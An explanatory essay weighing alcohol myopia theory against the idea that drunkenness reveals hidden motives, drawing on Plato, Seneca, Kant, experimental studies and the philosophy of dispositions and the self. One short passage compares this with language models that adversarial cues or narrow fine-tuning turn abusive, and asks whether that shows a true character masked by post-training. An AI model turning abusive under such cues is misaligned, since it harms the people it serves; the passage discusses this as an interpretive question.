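# Alcohol myopia theory and whether drunkenness reveals or distorts motives

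## What does "in vino veritas" claim, and what are the alternatives?

"In vino veritas" is a Latin proverb meaning "in wine there is truth". People quote it to say that drunk people show what they really think or want. A rival explanation of drunken behaviour is alcohol myopia theory, which the psychologists Claude Steele and Robert Josephs put into its best-known form in 1990. It holds that alcohol narrows attention to whatever is most noticeable, so the same person may be nasty in one situation and generous in another.

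Suppose a man known for being mild goes to a friend's birthday dinner. After the man has drunk six glasses of wine, the friend teases him about his job, and he replies loudly that at least he has not lived off his wife for ten years. On the way home, one guest says this is what he really thinks, and another says it was the drink. Many people have given both explanations at different times, depending on who had to apologise.

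It matters which guest is right. An apology the next morning changes little if the man has despised his friend for years, but if the wine and the teasing together produced the insult, the friend has learned more about the effects of wine than about the man. Room and Collins, in *Alcohol and Disinhibition* (1983), the proceedings of an American research conference, give "It was just the alcohol in her talking" as a typical excuse and note that courts often treat drunkenness as a partial excuse even for homicide.

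### The saying from Plato to Kant

The proverb is older in Greek than in Latin. Scholars trace it to a line by the poet Alcaeus, from around 600 BC, of which only the opening words survive: "Wine, dear boy, and truth". Athenaeus collects several variants in *Deipnosophistae*, a Greek miscellany about dining from around AD 200. In a fragment of comic dialogue, one speaker complains that wine has made the other a chatterer, and the other replies that this is why people say drunken men speak the truth. Athenaeus also links the three-footed wine bowl with the tripod of Apollo, the god of prophecy, because people expected truth from both. IAI's *The dangers of a sober society* quotes the writer Iain Gately on the ancient distrust of people who stayed sober at the wrong moment, because they thought before they spoke.

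People who quote the proverb may mean that drinkers blurt out what they know and believe, which is a claim about candour. They may instead mean that drinkers show what sort of people they are, which is a claim about character. The philosophers who discussed the matter treated the two claims differently.

Plato was interested in character. In Book I of the *Laws*, translated by R. G. Bury in *Plato in Twelve Volumes* (Plato, 1926), an unnamed Athenian discussing legislation with a Cretan and a Spartan compares a human being to a puppet on several cords. The passions are hard, steely cords, while reasoned judgement is a soft golden one that needs help to win. The speakers agree that when the puppet drinks, its pleasures, pains and lusts grow stronger, and that if it drinks enough, it loses its memories, opinions and thoughts entirely. They conclude that the drinker becomes like a young child,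 with very little control of himself.

The Athenian argues that a lawgiver needs to know how citizens behave when they feel confident and unafraid. Wine produces that feeling, and he calls it a "cheap and comparatively harmless test". Drinking with a man is a safer way to discover his savage temper than doing business with him, and a safer way to discover his lust than trusting him with one's family. Drinking parties also give people practice in resisting their own boldness.

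Plato's wine party is a more careful idea than the proverb, and can be read as a load test. An engineer who loads a beam until it sags learns how much it will bear, but would not conclude that it had been bent all along. The test's value depends on Plato's undefended assumption that the way a man behaves when drunk predicts what he will do with a contract, or with a neighbour's daughter, when he is sober. Only evidence from the same people in both conditions could establish that.

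The Roman Stoic Seneca came much closer to the proverb as people now understand it. In *On Drunkenness*, the eighty-third of his letters to his friend Lucilius, he wrote that drunkenness "does not create vice, it merely brings it into view". He thought that most people who avoid wrongdoing do so out of shame, and few because their inclinations are good, so their inclinations show when wine removes the shame.

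The rest of Seneca's letter is less consistent. He writes that drink makes the haughty man more arrogant and the ruthless man more cruel, which sounds as though it amplifies vices as much as it reveals them. Near the end he warns that repeated drunkenness makes the soul savage, and that the vices drink has generated persist when the drinker is sober. Perhaps he meant that one evening's drinking reveals a vice and years of drinking can create one, but he did not reconcile the two statements. His most famous example also fits poorly with the idea that drink reveals existing vices. Alexander the Great stabbed Clitus, his dearest and most loyal friend, at a banquet, and wished to die once he understood what he had done. Seneca told the story to show that drunkenness is a short madness, and he mentioned no hidden hatred of Clitus that the wine might have revealed.

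Seneca granted that drunk people commonly blurt things out, but he denied that one could count on it. Zeno, the founder of Stoicism, had argued that nobody entrusts a secret to a drunken man, that people do entrust secrets to a good man, and that a good man therefore will not get drunk. Seneca thought the argument ridiculous and answered it with counterexamples. The conspirators against Julius Caesar trusted Tillius Cimber, a notorious drinker, with the plot. Cossus, a prefect of Rome, once fell so deeply asleep in the Senate after a banquet that others had to carry him home, yet he never let a secret slip.

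Immanuel Kant took nearly the opposite position on both points. In *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View* (1798), he wrote that he did not think one could study a person's temperament or character by watching him drink. He reasoned that drink mixes a new fluid with those in the veins and stimulates the nerves in a new way, and so brings in a different temperament without showing the natural one any more clearly. The book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also reads the passage as advice against judging people's characters when they are drunk. But Kant approved of the candour that drink encourages. Cohen (2008), in *The Ultimate Kantian Experience*, quotes Kant's remark that drink loosens the tongue and also "opens the heart wide". Kant regarded that openness as a moral quality, at least in good-natured company that drinks moderately.

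So a Kantian could believe what the man at the birthday dinner said without concluding that he is cruel. The position is coherent, but Kant's evidence for it was thin. He observed that one drinker turns amorous, another boastful, another quarrelsome and another tearful or devout, and that all of them laugh about it the next day. Someone who believes that wine reveals character would expect the same variety, because people's characters differ. The laughter doesn't prove much either, because a man who meant every word would also have reason to laugh it off. Kant needed to compare how the same man behaves when equally drunk in surroundings that encourage different behavior.

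### Four accounts of one insult

The unmasking account holds that an altered state removes restraint and reveals a motive that was already there. On this view, the mild man had felt contempt for his friend for years but hid it out of politeness or fear. If that is right, the contempt should leave traces elsewhere, such as in a diary or a sour remark to a colleague, and he should be liable to say something similar at another drunken dinner even if nobody teases him. The account does not show that the hidden motive is more truly his than the restraint was, though people who hold it often add that judgement. If he thought his contempt unfair and kept quiet for ten years, his restraint also shows something about him.

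Simple disinhibition is easily confused with unmasking but is a more modest hypothesis. It holds that alcohol weakens the ability to hold back a response, whatever the surrounding cues. Room and Collins cite the popular version, "Alcohol depresses the higher centers of the brain", as an often pseudo-scientific explanation of why drinkers become aggressive or affectionate. The response need not reflect a long-standing motive. Sober people have flashes of irritation that they drop within a second, and the mild man may have voiced one of those. On this account, drink should loosen behaviour in every situation, even when there is a plain warning, and there is no reason to expect that a drunk person will ever be more restrained than a sober one.

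On the cue-driven account, behaviour in such a state follows whichever cue dominates, and would change if the cue changed. Alcohol myopia theory is the main form of this account for drink. A salient cue is a signal, in the surroundings or in the mind, that stands out and is easy to process. An impelling cue, such as an insult or a plea for help, pushes towards an act, while an inhibiting cue, such as the thought of punishment, holds an act back. At the dinner, the teasing was loud and immediate, while the man had to call ten years of friendship to mind. If the friend had burst into tears instead, the same wine might have made the man unusually tender. If the inhibiting cue had been the most salient, he might have behaved more carefully drunk than sober. This last prediction separates the cue-driven account most sharply from simple disinhibition. The drinker still contributes something on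 this account, since teasing provokes only someone who is capable of taking offence.

According to the expectancy account, people who have been drinking act as they believe drinkers act. Room and Collins describe the case for it in the early 1980s, when a number of researchers thought that culture linked alcohol to loss of restraint. For example, Americans in the eighteenth century believed that drink made people clumsy, and they came to believe that it made people violent only in the nineteenth. On this view, the mild man did what his society allows drunk people to do.

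These accounts can overlap. A real grudge, weakened self-control, a well-timed provocation and the knowledge that the wine would serve as an excuse may all have been present at one dinner. Finding out how much each contributes is harder, and a single anecdote is nearly useless for that.

### Terms for the experiments

A motive is whatever moves a person towards an act, such as a wish to hurt someone or to win approval. It can last a minute or a lifetime. A disposition is a standing tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions. An irritable man, for example, tends to snap when people provoke him, and he is still irritable while he sleeps. The guest who says "that is what he really thinks" infers a motive from one drunken act, and often infers a disposition from that motive. Both inferences can be wrong, partly because a disposition may be present without showing, or may seem to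 show when it is absent.

Researchers measure drunkenness by blood alcohol concentration. A concentration of 0.08 per cent, the legal limit for driving in most of the United States and in England, means 0.08 grams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood. Laboratory experiments commonly aim for a peak between 0.05 and 0.10 per cent. A man of average weight reaches that level after roughly three to five standard drinks (small glasses of wine or cans of ordinary beer) over about an hour, and most women reach it on fewer. Participants at the upper end are clearly drunk, but much less so than Alexander was at his banquet. Experimenters cannot ethically get people that drunk, so their results apply most directly to an ordinary evening out.

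People who know they have drunk alcohol also have beliefs about what it does, so experimenters have to separate the effects of the drug from the effects of those beliefs. They do this with a placebo group, whose members believe they have drunk alcohol but have had little or none. Typically they get tonic or juice with a few drops of spirit on the surface or the rim, so that the glass smells of alcohol. If drinkers and the placebo group behave alike, expectation may explain the behaviour; if they differ, the alcohol itself probably matters. Some researchers use a fuller version, the balanced placebo design, in which half the participants expect alcohol and half expect a soft drink, and half of each group actually gets alcohol. Room and Collins reported that in experiments of this kind belief had influenced behaviour more than the drink had. At higher doses, though, people can feel whether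 they are drunk, so the deception is less effective at the doses where alcohol should have the largest effects.

### The same question about language models

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Its developers then apply post-training, which turns it into an assistant with preferred behaviour, such as courtesy and a refusal to help with crimes. A persona is a consistent character that a model can take on, and the courteous assistant is one of many. An adversarial cue is text or a situation designed to make a model act against its post-training. When such a cue, or a small amount of further training on a narrow task, turns a courteous assistant abusive, observers divide much as the dinner guests did. Some think that post-training had only covered up the model's real character, which has now come through. Others think that the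 model followed the cue and would have followed a different one just as readily. The comparison does not require that a model have feelings or anything like intoxication, because the question in both cases is what unusual behaviour under unusual conditions is evidence of.

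## How does alcohol myopia theory say that drink changes behaviour?

Alcohol myopia theory says that drink changes behaviour mainly because drinkers fail to take in some of what is relevant to how they act. Steele and Josephs used myopia, the medical word for short sight, as a metaphor for this. *Alcohol and Violence in the Emergency Room*, a review of research on drink and aggression, quotes their description of a "state of shortsightedness" in which "superficially understood, immediate aspects of experience" have too much influence on what people do and feel.

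### From violent crime to a general theory

The idea began in research on violence. In a 1976 chapter on alcohol and violent crime, the sociologist Kai Pernanen argued that drinkers notice fewer of the cues that explain other people's behaviour. When a stranger jostles him at a bar, a drunk man may notice only the shove and conclude that the stranger meant it, while a sober man also notices the crowd and the stranger's apologetic face. Pernanen was describing an effect of alcohol on how people perceive and interpret events, whereas many earlier writers had assumed that drink released an urge to fight.

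In 1983, the psychologists Stuart Taylor and Kenneth Leonard suggested that alcohol may increase attention to "dominant, instigative cues" and reduce attention to "incompatible, inhibitory cues" (quoted in Quigley, Levitt and colleagues, 2018, *Alcohol, Self-Regulation and Partner Physical Aggression*). "Instigative" here means the same as impelling. Unlike Pernanen's drinker, who misreads the situation, theirs may understand an insult but lose sight of the reasons not to retaliate.

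Steele and Southwick (1985), in *Alcohol and social behavior I*, extended the argument from aggression to social behaviour in general, including self-disclosure and sexual adventurousness. They argued that drink should make a response more extreme when the person is in inhibition conflict, a state in which strong impelling and strong inhibiting cues bear on the same act, and should do very little without that conflict. They held that alcohol damages the processing people need in order to hold back, so impelling cues have more influence. This view offers no obvious way for drink to make anyone more restrained.

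In 1990, Steele and Josephs revised the theory to say that alcohol weakens any cue that takes effort to process, whether the cue encourages an act or discourages it. They also applied the theory to how drinkers feel and what they think of themselves. Quigley and colleagues call the revised theory the predominant current model of intoxicated behaviour.

Some recent work still uses the older version of the theory. In *Why Some but Not Others?*, Gleason, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe alcohol as narrowing attention towards impelling cues and away from inhibiting ones. This simplification is reasonable in a study of sexual risk, where arousal is usually more salient than the thought of an infection, but it leaves out the theory's prediction that alcohol can also make people more cautious.

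### How fewer cues make behaviour more extreme

If the mild man at the birthday dinner is sober when his friend teases him about his job, the remark stings, but he also notices that the friend is smiling and that other people are listening. He remembers that he would spend a week apologising for a cutting reply. Each of these thoughts takes a little effort, and his reply balances them.

Alcohol reduces his capacity for that work. Steele and Southwick list foreseeing bad consequences and recalling one's own standards among the abilities it impairs. As a result, he takes in fewer cues at once and processes each less fully. Experimenters have tested this step separately with attention tasks.

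Drink weakens the effect of some cues more than others. A salient cue takes hardly any effort to process, so a loud insult affects him almost as strongly when he is drunk as when he is sober. A remote or abstract cue, such as how the friend will feel tomorrow, depends on the capacity that he has lost. Since other cues now have little influence, his answer is closer to what the insult alone would produce. This is what the theory means by more extreme behaviour, and it can happen without any increase in his anger.

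The salient cue may also be a thought. Sevincer and Oettingen (2014), in *Alcohol myopia and goal commitment*, give the example of someone who dreams of becoming a famous musician. After a few drinks, she vividly imagines the acclaim but not her lack of skill, so she agrees to perform on stage.

Impelling cues usually affect a drunk person more than cues for restraint do, because an insult or an attractive stranger is present and concrete, while most reasons for restraint lie in the future or in a rule that one has to remember. This would explain why drink so often appears to remove restraint, and why the proverb seems right to people who have watched others drink. But the theory also allows a cue for restraint to have the stronger effect when it is present and concrete, like a bouncer standing at the door.

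### Excess, self-regard and relief

In "Alcohol Myopia: Its Prized and Dangerous Effects" (1990), Steele and Josephs used the same mechanism to explain three effects of alcohol. One is that social behaviour becomes more extreme. Drinkers insult, confide, flirt and give money away more freely than they would sober, and which of these they do depends on the cue.

Drink also gives people a better opinion of themselves. Moss, Albery and Rahman (2016), in *Exploring the alcohol-behaviour link*, describe an experiment on this that Mahzarin Banaji and Steele published in 1989. Participants rated how important each trait on a list was, where they stood on it and where they would ideally stand. In a later session they again rated where they stood, with their earlier answers in front of them. Banaji and Steele counted a trait as high in conflict if the participant had rated it important and placed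 themselves well short of their ideal, because the wish to look better would then conflict with the wish to be accurate.

The participants who had drunk alcohol raised their ratings on the high-conflict traits and barely changed the others. The placebo and sober groups did not inflate their ratings on either kind of trait. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because the drinkers could see their earlier answers. Alcohol myopia theory can explain the result with only the ordinary wish to think well of oneself and a weaker grasp of the evidence against doing so. A believer in unmasking might instead say that drink had uncovered a vanity that modesty normally hides.

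The remaining effect is relief from worry. Worrying takes effort, because one has to keep a bad prospect in mind and work out what might follow from it. A drinker attending to a conversation or a football match may not have enough capacity left to worry. If there is nothing else to attend to, the worry may be the most salient cue, and drink should then make it worse. Experiments on anxiety have tested these predictions.

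Sevincer and Oettingen found a similar effect on people's commitment to their goals. They asked students to name their most important goal in a relationship, such as getting to know someone they liked, and to estimate their chances of achieving it. The students then drank either alcohol or a placebo. In the placebo group, students with poor chances felt only weakly committed, but the drinkers felt strongly committed whatever their chances.

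In a second experiment, the drinkers had an average blood alcohol concentration of 0.05 per cent. Three weeks later, Sevincer and Oettingen asked the students what they had done about their goals. The drinkers had done no more than the placebo group, and in both groups the number of actions depended on how likely the students had thought they were to succeed before drinking. The drinkers' declarations were a poor guide to their later effort, which weakens the case for treating such declarations as the best evidence of what a person wants. It doesn't refute that view, because a person can want something badly and still not pursue it when it looks hopeless.

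### Thirty-four studies sorted by conflict

Steele and Southwick tested the idea of inhibition conflict with a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. They gathered published tests of alcohol's effect on 12 kinds of social behaviour from 34 studies. They rated each test as high or low in inhibition conflict and checked their ratings against those of independent judges. Conflict would be high, for example, if a participant had strong and equal reasons to retaliate and not to, and low if the participant had no particular reason to hold back.

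In low-conflict tests, drunk participants behaved about a tenth of a standard deviation more extremely than sober ones. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average.) In high-conflict tests, the difference was a full standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average drunk participant was more extreme than about 54 per cent of the sober group in a low-conflict test, which is barely noticeable, and more extreme than about 84 per cent in a high-conflict test.

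The effect of conflict also grew with the dose. Steele and Southwick checked whether beliefs about drink could explain the pattern and concluded that they could not. The most impressive part of the result is that the pattern held, with few exceptions, across the 12 behaviours. Steele and Southwick predicted the size of the effect from the structure of the situation, instead of treating each behaviour separately, as a list of "things that alcohol makes people do" would have to.

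Nobody randomly assigned the studies to high or low conflict, so the two sets may have differed in other ways, such as how emotional the task was. The meta-analysis also covered only published tests, and journals have long preferred positive results. A gap as large as ten to one is probably too big for these two problems to explain, but the exact figures may be wrong.

Gleason and colleagues found a similar pattern when they interviewed 26 men who drank and often had casual sex with other men, though interviews are much weaker evidence. Eleven said that drink affected the sexual risks they took, and these men were generally worried about infections. One of them described his state of mind when drunk: "I'm not thinking about the future. I'm thinking about the now." The other 15 reported no effect. Most of them saw little risk in what they did and would have done the same sober, so alcohol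 had hardly any inhibition to weaken. However, people's accounts of their own drunken decisions are not very reliable, and the researchers had designed the interviews around the theory.

Moss and colleagues are less willing to dismiss expectancies. They argue that people in a placebo group may react differently from one another, because heavier drinkers have stronger associations with alcohol and may respond more to the idea of it. They adapted Banaji and Steele's design for 60 students and served no alcohol. After the students had rated themselves on 40 traits, the computer appeared to break down. While an experimenter pretended to repair it, some students filled in a questionnaire about their own drinking. All the students then rated themselves again.

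The questionnaire made no difference overall. But among students who had filled it in, the heavier drinkers moved closer to their ideals on the high-conflict traits, much as Banaji and Steele's intoxicated participants had. That result was only just statistically significant, and a joint analysis of high-conflict and low-conflict traits was not significant. Moss and colleagues call the experiment a relatively small pilot. It suggests that a reminder of drink might be enough to produce behaviour that resembles alcohol myopia in some people, and that researchers should look at heavy and light drinkers separately.

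Expectancies are less convincing as an explanation of very drunken behaviour. In a chapter of *Alcohol and Interpersonal Violence* (1993), a collection from NIAAA, the American government's alcohol research institute, Pernanen noted that homicide victims have on average six to seven times the blood alcohol that experimenters can use before participants see through a placebo. He argued that impairment keeps getting worse across that range, while people's expectations can hardly get much stronger.

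### A worked example

Invented numbers can illustrate the mechanism, though no experiment has measured such forces. Suppose an impelling cue has a force of 8, an inhibiting cue has a force of 7, and behaviour depends on the difference. A sober person then has a balance of +1, a slight push towards the act. Suppose also that drink halves the force of whichever cue is less salient and leaves the other unchanged. Simple disinhibition would instead halve the inhibiting force in every situation.

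| Forces and salient cue | Sober | Drunk, if alcohol myopia theory is right | Drunk, if simple disinhibition is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impelling 8, inhibiting 7; impelling cue salient | +1 | +4.5 | +4.5 |
| Impelling 8, inhibiting 7; inhibiting cue salient | +1 | −3 | +4.5 |
| Impelling 8, inhibiting 1; impelling cue salient | +7 | +7.5 | +7.5 |

When the inhibiting force is only 1, drink halves it and moves the balance from 7 to 7.5. The person was going to act anyway and had little restraint to lose. This low-conflict case corresponds to the effect of a tenth of a standard deviation in the meta-analysis. When the inhibiting force is 7, halving it moves the balance from 1 to 4.5.

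A larger dose widens the gap between high and low conflict. If drink cuts the less salient force to a quarter of its strength, the high-conflict balance rises by 5.25 and the low-conflict balance by 0.75. This matches Steele and Southwick's finding that conflict mattered more at higher doses.

The example also separates a cue's force from its salience, which some descriptions of the theory conflate. Moss and colleagues, for instance, say that conflict is high when impelling and inhibiting cues are almost equally salient. But if the cues were equally salient, narrowed attention would not favour either one, and the theory could not predict what a drinker would do. It makes more sense to say that the two cues would influence a sober person about equally, but that one is easier to notice.

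Alcohol myopia theory and simple disinhibition predict the same results whenever the impelling cue is salient, so the meta-analysis, though good, cannot decide between them. Weakening an inhibition changes behaviour only if the inhibition was holding something back. Simple disinhibition therefore also predicts large effects under high conflict and small ones under low conflict, as does Seneca's view that wine removes shame.

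The theories make different predictions when the inhibiting cue is the salient one, because only alcohol myopia theory predicts that drink can push behaviour below the sober level, from +1 to −3 in the example. MacDonald, Fong and colleagues (2000) tested these predictions in *Alcohol myopia and condom use* by measuring people's intentions to take risks.

To count against disinhibition theory, drinkers in such a test have to be *more* restrained than sober people. If they were only as restrained, a strong warning might have cancelled out the effect of drink, which a flexible disinhibition theory could explain.

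Defenders of disinhibition could try to accommodate even this result, because the term is so loosely defined. In his 1993 chapter, Pernanen complained that it names no particular process. "Alcohol causes disinhibition" often means only that people do things drunk that they hold back from doing sober, which is what needs explaining. He argued that if disinhibition requires the drinker to notice a provocation first, it already depends on attention, and researchers need a model that covers both disinhibition and attention. The test is therefore evidence against only the simple version of disinhibition.

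Pernanen also objected to treating drinkers as passive objects on which alcohol acts. He thought they still select cues and try to make sense of the situation, using largely the same ideas as when sober. This fits alcohol myopia theory fairly well, and it helps correct the worked example, in which the drinker only adds up forces.

### Is the theory circular?

A sceptic can complain that no behaviour could count against the theory if researchers decide which cue was salient only after seeing what the drinker did. If a drunk man throws a punch, they can say the insult was salient, and if he walks away, they can say the thought of the police was.

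The complaint is fair about many everyday uses of the theory, but it is a much weaker objection to experiments in which researchers choose the salient cue beforehand. Sevincer and Oettingen asked participants to name an important ambition that they were unlikely to achieve, such as becoming a professional footballer. Participants drank either a placebo or enough alcohol to reach an average concentration of 0.07 per cent, then answered five questions about their commitment to the goal. For half of them, each question ended with a reminder in bold type that they thought they were unlikely to attain it.

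The drinkers and the placebo group were equally committed without the reminder, but with it the drinkers were less committed, as the theory had predicted. Sevincer and Oettingen found the same pattern when they flashed words such as "unattainable" too briefly for participants to notice, although psychologists have often failed to replicate such subliminal effects.

In the earlier experiments, drink made people with poor chances more committed, but here, without the reminder, it did not, which fits the theory less well. Perhaps asking for an unlikely ambition had already made everyone think about the poor odds. That is plausible, but it is also the kind of after-the-fact explanation that the sceptic objects to.

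Other researchers have chosen the cue in advance in studies of very different behaviours. Giancola and Corman (2007), in *Alcohol and Aggression*, gave intoxicated participants a distracting task during a hostile contest and found them less aggressive than a placebo group. Wagner, Sevincer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that drinkers should gamble less persistently and less riskily if something makes their low chances of winning salient, and they gave the result in their title, *Alcohol Intake Can Reduce Gambling Behavior*.

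Researchers can also measure attention separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. In another experiment, Sevincer and Oettingen did this by asking participants to write freely about their goals and having two raters who did not know the hypothesis sort the statements. The drinkers wrote more about how desirable the goal was and less about whether they could reach it, and the statements about desirability statistically accounted for their stronger commitment. In *Alcohol Causes Aggression. Can It Reduce Aggression Too?*, Parrott draws on an experiment with Kathryn Gallagher that also combined a cognitive test with a behavioural one. Parrott thinks distraction is a promising way to reduce drunken aggression, but notes that nobody has tried it in natural settings.

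The theory becomes harder to test as researchers add to it. In *Alcohol Myopia Revisited* (2010), a review that applies the theory to behaviours ranging from drink-driving to disinhibited eating, Giancola and colleagues propose five mechanisms that might link narrowed attention to aggression: negative mood, anger, hostile brooding, self-awareness and empathy. Each is plausible, but unless researchers measure it at the time, they could also use it to explain a failed prediction afterwards by identifying a new salient cue.

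Cues in the mind are the most difficult because they depend on who is drinking. An experimenter can print a warning in bold type and know that everyone has seen it. But at a party, a glance that all the other guests miss can be salient to a husband partly because he is jealous.

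## What would it mean for drink to reveal a motive?

People who say that drink revealed a motive may be making three separate claims. The existence claim is that the motive was there before the drinking began. The strength claim is that it was stronger, or more lasting, than the motives that opposed it. The ownership claim is that it is more truly the person's own than the restraint that held it back. The guest who said that the mild man's insult showed what he really thinks probably meant all three. But a motive can exist before the first glass without being strong or any more the man's own than his politeness.

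### A real motive can be a weak one

Suppose the mild man does feel some contempt for his friend. Two or three times a year he thinks the friend has been lazy and lucky, and is annoyed for an hour. The rest of the time he is fond of the friend, lends him money and looks forward to seeing him. At the birthday dinner, the wine and the teasing bring out the annoyance. The guest is right that the contempt existed beforehand, but would be wrong to conclude that ten years of affection had been a pretence.

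Suppose, using invented numbers like those in the earlier worked example, that the man's contempt has a force of 5 and that his affection and other reasons for keeping quiet have a combined force of 9. When he is sober, the balance is −4 and he says something pleasant. If the contempt is salient and drink halves the opposing force to 4.5, the balance is +0.5 and he says the insult. Drink left the contempt at 5 and temporarily weakened the motives opposing it, so the insult doesn't show that contempt is his stronger motive.

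It isn't obvious how to measure the strength of a motive. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, a philosophical article on what makes an action free, notes that one measure is whether the person acts on the desire. By that measure, the contempt was stronger at ten o'clock that night and the affection was stronger on every other evening for ten years. Watson thinks this measure may be trivial, because saying that someone acted on their strongest desire would then explain nothing. A more useful measure would include how often a motive prevails, over how long, and against how much opposition. One drunken insult counts for little on that measure, although ten years of politeness may reflect a dislike of confrontation as well as affection.

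Some motives are only seconds old. Watson describes a squash player who is losing humiliatingly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The desire is real, but the player sees nothing good about injuring the man, not even something good that other reasons outweigh. Suppose he had been drinking at lunch and did swing the racquet. The desire did not exist before lunch, but he may already have had a disposition to feel such urges when losing.

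### Masks, mimics and the drunken insult

The simplest philosophical analysis of dispositions is that an object is disposed to do something in certain conditions if and only if it would do it in those conditions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Dispositions*, 2006). A glass, for example, is disposed to break when struck if it would break when struck. The guest at the dinner reasons in much the same way that because the man insulted his friend when drunk, he must have been disposed to. In the 1990s, philosophers found counterexamples to this analysis, which are useful for thinking about drink.

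Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird both discussed a fragile glass inside protective packing. If someone drops the box, the glass survives because the packing blocks the process that leads from a blow to a breakage, but the glass is fragile the whole time. Johnston calls the packing a mask, and Bird calls it an antidote. A masked disposition is present, but something keeps it from showing.

A disposition is mimicked when it seems to show itself but is absent. David Lewis's example is a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck. A man who hates styrofoam hears the sound, rushes in and tears the dish apart. The dish broke after a blow, but it was not fragile. In a more ordinary case, a woman sneezes whenever her friend's cat jumps on the sofa, because the cat knocks dust out of the cushions. Everyone thinks she is allergic to cats, but she would sneeze just as much if a child jumped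 on the sofa. Lewis held that a fragile object breaks by a direct and standard process, and the angry man's intervention is not such a process. Likewise, the woman's sneezes do not come about in the way a cat allergy would produce them.

In a 1994 article, C. B. Martin imagined a dead electrical wire attached to a device that senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes it live just in time. The wire would conduct electricity if touched, but it has no disposition to do so until the device acts. Martin's device changes the disposition itself, unlike packing, which leaves a glass as fragile as before.

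On the unmasking account, the man's contempt is like the glass, his politeness is like the packing, and the wine removes the packing. On the cue-driven account, the insult may be a mimic, a remark that sounds exactly like a contemptuous one but comes from a man with no standing contempt for his friend. He has an ordinary dislike of ridicule, and he replies with the most hurtful thing that comes to mind because the reasons against saying it have little influence on him. Kant's opinion that drink brings in a different temperament is closer to Martin's device, since the man would then be contemptuous for one evening only. The comparison is loose because the device responds to the touch, while the wine was already affecting the man before the teasing began.

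We cannot tell from the insult alone which of these happened, just as we cannot tell from a sneeze alone whether the woman has an allergy. Her friends could find out by bringing the cat into a clean room and by letting a child jump on the sofa. Similarly, we could give the man the same wine with the same friend, who this time does not tease him, and then have a stranger tease him instead. If he feels contempt for his friend, he should sooner or later show it without being teased, and he should not show it to a stranger. If the insult was a mimic, he would treat the stranger much the same way. We can also try to remove the mask without wine, by asking him in confidence what he thinks of his friend.

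Choi and Gundersen, whose reply the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, deny that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck. They say it is disposed to break when struck without its packing. By the same reasoning, the mild man is not disposed to insult his friend when teased, but he is disposed to do so when teased after six glasses of wine. That is probably true, but believers in unmasking and believers in myopia can both accept it, so it does not settle the guests' argument. The guests disagree about words such as "contemptuous", which, like "fragile", do not specify the conditions. It is unclear whether twisting and shaking test fragility in the way striking does, and just as unclear whether six glasses of wine and a joke about one's job are a fair test of contempt.

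The comparison with packing has another weakness, which is that packing is a separate object from the glass. Lewis thought that dispositions depend only on what an object is like in itself. An exact duplicate of the glass outside its box would be fragile, so the packed glass is fragile too. But an exact duplicate of the mild man would also have his affection for his friend, because the affection is part of what he is like. Philosophers still disagree about whether a mask can be part of the thing that has the disposition. If it can't, then a man whose own kindness reliably stops him from being cruel has no disposition to cruelty for the kindness to mask. The idea of a mask works best for restraint that comes from outside, such as an employer in the next chair, and worst for restraint that comes from something the man cares about. Seneca's shame is somewhere in between, since it is a person's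 own feeling about what other people will think.

### Whose motive is it?

Agreeing on which motives exist and how strong they are would not settle the claim about ownership. Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known example in 1971, and Sripada (2015) quotes it at length in *Self-expression*. An addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to resist the drug, but he always gives in. His desire for the drug exists, and it is stronger than his other desires in the sense that he acts on it. Frankfurt nevertheless called the man "helplessly violated by his own desires".

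Frankfurt explained this by noting that people have desires about their desires. He called wanting a particular desire to move one to act a "second-order volition." The addict wants his desire to abstain to guide what he does, and according to Pomona College's course notes on Frankfurt, his will is unfree because it is not the will he wants to have. If the mild man wishes that his flashes of contempt never moved him to speak, the contempt is in this sense less his own than his restraint is.

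Watson objected that a second-order volition is just one more desire, so adding it to a conflict does not explain why any of the desires should represent the person. He distinguished desiring something from valuing it. A person's values are the principles and ends that he would describe, in a "cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as making up a good and defensible life. Watson wrote that a desire, or a condition such as drunkenness, can temporarily colour someone's judgement, so that he thinks a thing worth doing only while the influence lasts. He suspected that such judgements are often partly self-deceptive. A drunk man who insists that he means every word may be reporting a judgement that he will no longer hold when sober.

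But Watson's view doesn't always favour the sober self. He thought that inhibitions acquired in childhood could be as alien to a person as any appetite. For instance, someone with a puritan upbringing may judge that sexual pleasure is worthwhile and still feel guilty about it. Similarly, a man whose father taught him never to tell his friends he loves them may think the rule is stupid but be able to break it only after a few drinks. On Watson's view, the wine helps him act on his values. The proverb could therefore be right about his drunken tenderness even if it is wrong about his drunken insults.

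Of the philosophers discussed here, Sripada comes closest to "in vino veritas". He rejects the idea that the self consists of what people endorse, and argues that the "deep self" is made up of a person's cares. To care about something is to want it for its own sake, to want to go on caring about it, to be inclined to judge it good, and to have emotions that depend on how it fares. People can be mistaken about what they care about, and calm reflection does not always correct them. Sripada's example is Watson's puritan, who might go on judging sex sinful in his most sober moments. Perhaps only "a state of unbridled lust" would make him realise what he cares about.

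Sripada still doesn't think that every impulsive act expresses the self. An act expresses a care only if the care helps motivate it. He imagines a father, Jimmy, whose son is missing in Afghanistan. Jimmy worries so much that he gets a headache, and he takes an aspirin. His love for his son caused him to take the aspirin but didn't motivate him to take it, so taking it doesn't express that love.

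Another of Sripada's characters, Jeeves, is more like the man at the dinner. Jeeves is nearly always deferential to his disagreeable boss, but one day the boss insults him once too often and Jeeves angrily tells him to back off. Sripada believes that people can have conflicting cares and that an act may express just one of them. Jeeves may care deeply about pleasing people in authority and also care a little about being treated with respect. In that case his outburst is out of character but still his own. If he had been in a blind rage unconnected to anything he cared about, perhaps because of a mental disorder, the outburst would have been alien to him.

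The mild man may also have been defending his dignity. If so, his insult did express something he cares about, being respected, and on Sripada's view he is responsible for it. But he need not have felt any contempt for his friend. The guest who heard his real opinion in the remark would be right that it came from a real motive, but would have mistaken that motive for contempt.

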